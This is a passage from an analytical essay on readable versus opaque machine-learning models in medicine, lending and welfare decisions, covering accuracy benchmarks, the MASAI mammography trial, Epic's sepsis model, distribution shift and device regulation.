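The ecological work shows that the method can be fully transparent, but it gives little support to the claim that the four barriers have been overcome. Kalmykov and Kalmykov say that a general AI would need a theory that applies equally to any subject, and that no such formal theory exists yet. Medicine is a particularly hard case. London defended opaque models because doctors often lack a good theory of why a treatment works, and without one the rules cannot be derived.

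### Rules around a network

A hybrid design keeps the network for the tasks it does well and adds explicit rules where people need reasons for a decision. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) proposes an "ethico-legal governor", a rule-based program that surrounds an opaque system. When the system proposes an action, the governor searches a formal version of the law for a justification. For example, if a network proposed to stop someone's housing benefit, the governor might find a justification in the claimant's savings being over the limit. If it found no lawful ground, it could block the decision.

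The reason the governor finds need not be the one that produced the network's decision. Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare this to the way people often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards, and society judges them by whether those reasons meet its standards. Checking for an acceptable reason may be enough to stop a plainly unlawful decision, but it is weaker against selective treatment. Suppose 100 claimants have made the same small mistake on a form, which is a lawful ground for stopping payment, and the network proposes to stop payment only to the 20 with foreign names. The governor would find a valid justification in all 20 cases, and someone would have to compare them with the other 80 to see what was wrong.

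*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) gives the rules a larger role. In its design, a language model reads the documents in a case, but a Bayesian network makes the inference. This network is a diagram of the relevant facts, with a probability for each link between them, which experts can draw up in advance.

Suppose a claimant says she is out of work. Officials have recorded that 5% of such claimants have a job, that 60% of those with a job have a recent payslip on file, and that 4% of the others do too, perhaps for a job that has just ended. If the language model finds a recent payslip, the chance that she has a job is

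(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 44%

The claimant can contest a decision based on this figure by showing that the payslip belongs to her sister, or by arguing that many more than 4% of newly unemployed people have one. Under Leonelli's proposal, an official body would have to approve any change to the network, and the system would send inconsistent readings back to the language model to be checked again.

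This is a much better basis for an appeal than an unfaithful explanation, but it is still only a proposed design. Leonelli calls converting text into the variables of the Bayesian network its most uncertain part. If the language model misses a letter from the claimant's employer, the inference will be wrong even though it is fully readable.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 are right by multiplying them, whether they came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

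People can also check a mathematical proof without understanding the network that wrote it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people need to check only that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

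An opaque producer is harmless here because mathematicians have an exact definition of a correct proof and a computer can apply it cheaply. Some parts of a life-critical decision come close to this:

| Decision | What someone can check at the time | What nobody can check at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | Whether the dose is within the approved range | Whether the patient will recover |
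| Criminal sentence | Whether the term is within the legal limits | Whether the person will offend again |
| Loan | Whether the monthly payments add up | Whether the applicant will repay |

A governor could enforce everything in the middle column, whatever kind of model proposed the decision. The predictions in the last column are usually the reason for using a model.

Checking a program's output is most useful in medicine, because doctors can often test a diagnosis directly. An opaque program could propose kidney swaps between donor-patient pairs, and a laboratory could test each match before anyone operated. The program's opacity would do little harm to the patients who got a kidney, though the tests wouldn't show whether it had been fair to those still waiting. When a doctor suspects sepsis, a blood culture may identify the bacteria, but it can miss an infection and often takes a day or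 more, so the doctor has to decide about antibiotics before the result arrives.

A court can check in seconds whether the length of a sentence complies with the statute, but people disagree about what makes a sentence fair, so no program can settle fairness by applying a definition. A prediction of behaviour has a right answer, but the decision based on it sometimes prevents anyone from learning that answer. If a judge keeps someone in prison because of a high risk score, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

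## Whether readable models are less accurate

London and Rudin disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Researchers can test this by giving readable and opaque models the same cases and counting the mistakes.

Many people trace the belief that accuracy and simplicity conflict to Leo Breiman, who argued for it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman, who had helped to develop both single decision trees and random forests, gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and a forest an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. The statistician David Hand later found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones on a standard collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Breiman and Hand could both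 be right, and the remaining gap could matter a great deal to a hospital even if it doesn't matter to a shop.

### The FICO credit data

FICO released its credit dataset for a competition to explain opaque models. The models use 23 features of a person's credit history to predict whether they will default on a loan. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought no readable model could be accurate on this dataset.

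| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree with 7 end points | about 72% | not given |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.3% | 0.790 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Most of these scores varied by about two percentage points across parts of the data, so the order of the models means little. But a decision tree that fits on a postcard, which a program found in 8.1 seconds, did about as well as a neural network.

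The tree may still be less useful to a bank. It can give at most seven scores, so it treats many applicants as equally risky. A bank that wanted to lend to exactly the safest third might not find a suitable cut-off. The dataset also seems to contain unusually hard cases, with about as many defaults as repayments. One of its features is an outside estimate of risk, which may already reflect some complex modelling.

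### A gap of 17 pairs in 1,000

A newer comparison shows a small advantage for opaque models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used 13 real datasets, eight of which have a yes-or-no outcome, such as diabetes, heart disease or spam. They trained four kinds of opaque model, including boosted trees and neural networks, on 20 splits of each dataset. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model, which has one curve for each feature, and 0.883 for a plain weighted sum.

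If 1,000 pairs each contained one patient with a disease and one without, the opaque models would rank 917 pairs correctly and the additive model 900. The gap might be wider if the comparison used the best opaque model for each dataset, since 0.917 is an average over all four kinds.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which a sum of separate effects leaves out. An additive model that also includes terms for some pairs of features, like the one for pneumonia, might close part of that gap.

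They also turned SHAP scores into one curve per feature and added the curves up, which gave an AUC of 0.895. A bank that explains an opaque model with such curves therefore tells people about as much as the additive model would have. The bank still benefits from the interactions between features, but its explanation leaves them out.

### Where readable rules fail on kidneys

A readable model can do well on average and still do badly in some cases. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of these kidneys never reach a patient, and many deteriorate while staff offer them to one person after another on the waiting list. Staff can place a kidney faster by skipping the list, but this is unfair to the people near the top. Pollack and colleagues therefore built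 models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and tested them on 21,574 kidneys.

Their system combines two readable models, a decision tree and a list of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a range for the chance of early acceptance. Pollack and colleagues treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the normal list as twice as bad as skipping the list needlessly, which puts the cut-off at

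1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

The system follows a rule only if the rule's whole range is on one side of two-thirds. For example, a range of 92% to 94% keeps the kidney on the normal list, while a range of 49% to 71% is inconclusive. If neither readable model gives a conclusive result, or their results conflict, the system uses XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, which Pollack and colleagues used as a stand-in for human experts.

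| Which readable models decided | Kidneys | Accuracy of readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in agreement | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule list | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or in conflict | 1,393 (6.5%) | none | 70.4% |

These figures imply that the readable rules made about 290 more mistakes than XGBoost would have. About 220 of the extra mistakes were on the 3,060 kidneys for which only one readable model gave a confident prediction. Uncertain cases were most common among kidneys of middling quality. A transplant service could pass all the uncertain cases to the opaque model or an expert and still use readable rules for the other 79%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

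The test set included 2,738 kidneys that had gone to waste despite fairly good quality scores. The combined system flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Some of the 159 extra kidneys might still have found no recipient, but missing them is the kind of loss that London was worried about.

However, the models learned to predict what people had done with kidneys in the past, which wasn't always the right thing to do. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to compare 113 of the readable rules with medical research, and it suggested reversing eight. In six of the eight, signs of acute kidney injury in the donor counted toward a prediction of refusal, but recent studies suggest that some injured kidneys last as long as others after a transplant. An opaque model that predicts these refusals more exactly will score higher on accuracy without being a better guide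 to what doctors should do. The audit was only exploratory, and doctors would have to confirm its suggestions.

### Results across many tables

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study that compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a readable model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy. That is a good reason to try a readable model first, although it would be less accurate on about three datasets in ten.

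Additive models have done particularly well. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the results strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

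*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with results for 430 datasets. On the most common measures, including AUC, neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though their advantage shrank over time. The evidence is incomplete because the papers reported the number of cases, the number of features and the network size for only 21% of the datasets.

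Neural networks are not always the strongest opponents on tables, though. TabArena is a public ranking of models that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, began with 16 models and 51 carefully chosen datasets. It includes the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. TabArena uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win on this share of datasets:

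1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* has a copy of the ranking from June 2026, which gives EBM 1272 points and XGBoost 1375. With a lead of 103 points, XGBoost should beat EBM about 64% of the time. LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, is about 160 points ahead of EBM and should beat it about 72% of the time. EBM ranks just above the random forest, which Breiman called an A+ predictor. An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so these gaps could come from many wins by tiny margins.

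Opaque models have also improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions from a new table with little or no further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of them, TabPFN, scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a later version had a higher AUC than CatBoost, the best of the older methods, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best opaque model, even on credit data.

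The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models varies between datasets, and much of that variation is explained by noise in the outcomes, which the Rashomon-set argument relies on. In the FICO data, every model got more than a quarter of cases wrong. Predictions of reoffending are similarly error-prone, and a model using only age and criminal history has matched the accuracy of COMPAS.

Simple models don't always work on data that come in a table, because some tables have clear but complicated patterns. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each possible outcome and then takes the average. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a single decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942.

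### Images, speech and free text

Readable models have an advantage with tables, because a column such as age or debt means something on its own, while a single pixel or a hundredth of a second of sound means almost nothing. A scorecard that assigned points to individual pixels would not be useful. In the INSEAD Knowledge article, the researchers accept that an opaque model may sometimes be the only practical choice for diagnosis from images.

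Developers of readable image models usually keep the neural network and simplify its last step. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that recognises each class, such as a species of gull, by at most five features. In earlier tests, allowing more than five brought no significant improvement.

This result, like Rudin's with the bird networks, suggests that a readable last step reduces accuracy only slightly, but people may not understand the features it uses. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained the five-feature model on a mixture of birds and cars, it learned features that responded to both. Their new method splits such features, and it separated the birds from the cars perfectly. They also cite an experiment in which a network that explains its answers by showing similar examples represented birds using only pictures of cars, so it could identify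 a bird correctly and still give a useless explanation.

Models that first score named concepts have a related problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) explains that the scores can carry hidden signals unrelated to the concepts' names. Readable models for images, and Steerling for text, can lose only a little accuracy, but they are "readable" in a much looser sense than a scorecard is.

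### How a test can create or hide a gap

The definition of "readable" also affects comparisons on tabular data. The INSEAD researchers think people can understand about seven rules. The kidney system has 80 rules as well as a tree, and the additive model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses an even looser definition. Its model predicts by weighting past cases and combining their outcomes, so a refused loan applicant could see which earlier borrowers counted most. But an opaque network decides which borrowers are similar. The model averaged 82.87% accuracy on 55 datasets, against 83.33% for the best version of the opaque model it builds on. This small gap is little evidence of how much accuracy a seven-rule tree would lose.

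The choice of readable model also affects accuracy. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two groups. They could not reliably predict the best method from a dataset's general characteristics. A researcher who tries one readable model and ten opaque ones is therefore likely to find a gap in accuracy that trying more readable models would have narrowed. Testing more of them takes time, because the methods that look for the smallest possible model were much slower to train.

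Developers also have to tune a model by choosing settings such as the number of trees. On part of TabArena, *xRFM* (2025) gives XGBoost a rating of 1188 with its default settings and 1373 after tuning. This 185-point gain is larger than the gap between XGBoost and EBM on the full ranking. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, found that tuning barely changed EBM's AUC on three datasets. A test that leaves both models on their default settings may therefore make the readable one look better than it would if both were tuned.

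Liyanage and Thayasivam also show that small differences in scores can be unreliable. They quote a published AUC of 0.898 for EBM on heart disease, against 0.851 for XGBoost, but EBM reached only 0.887 when they ran it themselves. On larger datasets about income and card fraud, the published scores for EBM and XGBoost were nearly identical.

A badly chosen measure can hide a large difference. In the card-fraud test, EBM caught 97 of 123 frauds and raised 10 false alarms among 71,079 legitimate payments, so it was right 99.95% of the time. A program that labelled every payment legitimate would catch no fraud and still be right 99.83% of the time. The kidney results also depend on the measure. The readable system was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, but the penalty for its mistakes was 9.1% higher on the scale that Pollack and colleagues chose.

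### A test for one hospital

A hospital cannot choose a sepsis model from a general ranking. Erickson and colleagues, for example, left out data affected by distribution shift, and a hospital's patients change from year to year. The hospital would need to build the models on its own older records and test them on more recent ones. It should compare several kinds of readable model with the best current opaque ones, and put the same effort into tuning each. Nurses should also try to work out some scores from the readable models, to check that they can.

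The measure of accuracy should match the decision the model is used for. If a hospital's staff can deal with 20 alerts a day, the hospital should set each model's cut-off to produce 20 a day and count how many cases of sepsis each model catches in time.

The test also has to be large enough. Suppose that out of 100 sepsis cases, the opaque model catches 62 and the readable one 55. If 12 of these patients were caught only by the opaque model and five only by the readable one, the comparison depends on 17 people. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. With 1,000 cases and a split of 120 to 50, they would do so very rarely.

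Before seeing the results, the hospital should decide how many missed cases it would accept in return for a model its staff can check. If the readable model misses more than that, the hospital can look at where the extra misses occur. If they are concentrated in a small group of patients, as they were with the kidneys, the readable model could handle everyone else.

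## Medicine: whether test results are enough

London's defence of opaque models depends on trials that compare them with current care. One of the best examples is MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an opaque model helped screen women for breast cancer.

### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists are scarce, and even two of them miss some cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system.

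According to Lang (2023), Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The marks showed the radiologists where to look, but not why the system had marked those areas.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number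 of cases behind them:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support "non-inferior" if the top of the interval was below 1.20, which would rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The result narrowly met this criterion. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers, because the results are compatible with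 anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The difference in sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, since one that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But it is unclear how much the women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused any harm. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show how many of them mattered.

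The saving in radiologists' time is much clearer. Health Imaging reports that, in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI support and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44%. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reason alone, as long as the women are no worse off.

So outcome evidence can justify using a model that nobody understands. Researchers did not need to know how Transpara reached its scores to count the cancers found or missed when radiologists used it. But the evidence applies to the whole procedure, in which at least one radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The study also covered only one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it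 did not record race or ethnicity.

The same software needs new evidence if a hospital uses it differently. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in which scans that Transpara rated as low risk counted as normal, while the rest were read twice with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. These results are good, but they don't include cancers in the scans that counted as normal. Only a later count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could reveal those.

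### Epic's sepsis model and its retests

Epic's first sepsis model also had test results, which put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates to between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

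Part of the difference arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, each for its own definition of sepsis.

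The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its scores reflected what doctors already suspected. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

The 2021 findings now apply mostly to an old version of the product. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports. When they counted only the scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version had done much worse on a similar check. Independent tests exposed a weak model, and its replacement did better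 in later ones, which is how London's approach is supposed to work.

The newer results still depend on what the researchers counted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently during 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis:

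| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The mix of patients also made the model look better than it would to a doctor on a ward. In 68% of the visits, patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. It is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a serious infection. Among patients who were admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, though it did not fall when they used cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff instead. It's therefore still uncertain how much the model adds to what doctors already suspect.

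### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Neural networks can use cues in medical images that have nothing to do with disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH.

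A network could do well on this mixture by identifying the hospital each X-ray came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining their lungs, gives an AUC of about 0.86. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One possible cue was the metal marker that staff place at the edge of an X-ray to show left or right, because hospitals use different markers.

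The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two places that supplied its training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The first test followed the usual rules, since none of its X-rays had been used in training. It failed to reveal the problem because the cue was as useful in the test as in training.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports similar cues in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers now know to look for them and can train on more varied images. Transpara's developers, for example, used examinations from institutions in more than ten countries. But variety alone won't solve the problem. In the pneumonia study, the cue was useful because the researchers had combined data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease. Developers also need to balance those rates,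 or test the network at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

### How a shift defeats a valid test

The sepsis and X-ray models both had trouble with distribution shift. A test on a random sample of patients estimates

average error = Σ (share of patients in group g) × (error rate in group g)

and either the shares or the error rates can be different somewhere else.

Wong and colleagues think Epic's second version is probably better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient arrives than sepsis that starts in hospital. Suppose a model catches 80% of the cases that start outside hospital and 40% of those that start inside. In a community hospital where 80% of cases start outside, it will catch 72% of all cases. In a cancer centre where only 30% do, it will catch 52%. Testing the model on a million sepsis cases from the community hospital would measure the 72% to within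 about a tenth of a percentage point, but that figure would still be wrong for the cancer centre.

This kind of shift is fairly easy to handle if the researchers report results for each group separately, because the cancer centre can then weight them by its own share of patients in each group. A change in the error rates is harder to handle. If a hospital begins taking a blood culture from everyone with a fever, a model that learned to treat a culture as a sign of a doctor's suspicion will give too many patients high scores. Nobody can work out its new error rate from the old results, so the hospital has to collect new ones.

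A model can affect the results used to judge it. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after staff have taken a culture and started antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to do both for a patient without sepsis, that patient may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the four hospitals switched to the new model, and all of them had already been using alerts from the old one.

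A randomised trial gives some protection against shift, because a change in the patients or the scanners should affect both groups. This protection ends with the trial, because there is no longer a comparison group. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, therefore wants continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such systems.

Models can also perform well outside the health system they came from. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of another provider, Summa Health. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

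### The arithmetic of rare failures

Tests are good at measuring common errors and bad at ruling out rare ones. If a model fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a developer needs 300,000 cases without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs roughly 474,000 cases.

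Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss rare faults. Suppose a software fault could make Transpara attach one woman's score to another woman's scan, but this happened to none of the 53,043 women in the AI group. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 17,700. For a subgroup of 600 women with an unusual condition, the rate could be as high as 1 in 200.

These figures also hold only if someone notices every failure and the failures are independent. A cancer can stay hidden for years. If a faulty update reaches hundreds of hospitals on the same night, thousands of patients may get wrong scores, and results from 300,000 cases the week before the update will not reveal the fault.

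Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software such as an airliner's flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of such systems may aim for no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, but any change to the software would mean starting again.

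Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agree on. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together, and proving that would take an impractical amount of testing too. A hospital that used two opaque models to check each other would have the same difficulty, especially if both were trained on data from the same patients.

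Most medical uses have a much lower standard to meet, because the alternative is current care, which often fails. In MASAI, standard double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers that doctors found by the end of the follow-up. A new system can improve on that without being nearly perfect. To meet its 20% margin, the trial had to rule out an increase of about one interval cancer for every 2,800 women, which was possible with 106,000 participants. Most medical errors also harm one patient at a time, and a doctor may catch some of them. Waiting for stronger proof also leaves patients without the better system.

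The weaker target is harder to defend when a machine acts on its own. If a fault in the program controlling insulin pumps makes thousands of them give an overdose on the same day, people may be unable to step in. Such a system is more like flight controls than a program that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist, and a good average result in a trial would not be enough.

### What device rules require

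In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that helps doctors make decisions if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, whether or not that information is about a patient, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

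For this last condition, FDA recommends giving doctors a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing test results. Doctors don't have to be able to redo the calculation. FDA adds that they will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient. But software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review this information. FDA also notes that people rely too much on automated advice when they are in a hurry.

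By these standards, programs that analyse mammograms or raise an alarm for sepsis are devices. The law doesn't ban opaque models. It exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can review its advice, and requires other software to go through the FDA's usual process.

That process can require much less evidence than MASAI provided. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a trial of patient outcomes. FDA's more detailed guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft from January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a top priority for the agency in fiscal 2027. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

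The European Union already regulates AI medical devices under its Medical Device Regulation, and will add requirements from its AI Act. Trade associations for device makers wanted a single set of rules, but most AI devices will have to meet both, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AI Act's requirements for these devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

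| | United States | EU device law, in force | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Usually a comparison with a device already on sale | Clinical evaluation, which an outside body checks for most AI software | Appropriate accuracy and robustness for the intended use |
| Monitoring | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Makers report serious incidents and collect data on performance in use | Makers monitor performance, and the system keeps logs |
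| Updates | New review for significant changes, unless FDA has approved a plan for them | Outside body reviews significant changes | New assessment for substantial changes that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment |
| Clinician's review | A condition for avoiding device regulation | Instructions explain the device's purpose, performance and limits | Users can interpret outputs and override them |

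A user can interpret a model's output without being able to follow its calculation. A maker might try to meet the EU requirement with a clear score, a stated error rate and staff training, but it isn't yet clear how much more regulators will want. Neither the American nor the European rules require every AI device to have a readable model or a randomised trial.

The European rules may change again before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament was due to vote in December on simplifying the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación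 de los reglamentos* (2026).

### What a readable model would have added

A readable model would probably have added little to MASAI. A scorecard can't interpret mammograms, but a network like the one Rudin's group built to identify birds might show a radiologist which earlier tumour a suspicious area resembled, which could help the radiologist dismiss a false alarm. The researchers would still have needed the trial to count interval cancers. If the network had also missed more tumours, some women would have been worse off for the sake of an explanation their radiologist could manage without.

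In the chest X-ray case, a readable model with clearly named features could have exposed the problem before any outside test. Few doctors would accept a scorecard that gave three points for "X-ray taken at Mount Sinai". A model that compares patches of an image is less certain to help, because someone would have to notice that it was matching metal markers and realise why. Even then, only a test in Indiana would show how much accuracy the model lost there.

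Epic's first sepsis model was simple enough to read, but the company kept the details secret. If doctors had seen that antibiotics raised the score, they could have objected that the model was partly predicting what they already suspected. They could not have learned from the weights that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, or that the AUC at Michigan would be 0.63. A hospital that chose this model over its more complicated replacement would have had the less accurate one, though its simplicity may not have been why it was less accurate.

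The clearest advantage of readable models is in finding rare failures. The four-item card for predicting hospital readmissions has only 16 possible combinations of answers, so two nurses could check the arithmetic for all of them in an afternoon. Someone who could only test the card as a black box, on patients as they arrived, would need 300,000 correct results to show that it miscalculates fewer than 1 in 100,000 scores. But the card could calculate every score correctly and still give a low risk to a patient with a dangerous illness that isn't on it. The hospital would have to follow real patients to find out how often that happens.

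## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Advocates of readable models and defenders of after-the-fact explanations both say that people who can see why a model gave an answer can overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them wrong answers from a model and counting how many they accept.

### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose a model judges 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes but also overturns 45 right answers. That leaves 895 right, so the review has made the results slightly worse, even though the reviewer caught 40% of the errors and left 95% of the right answers alone.

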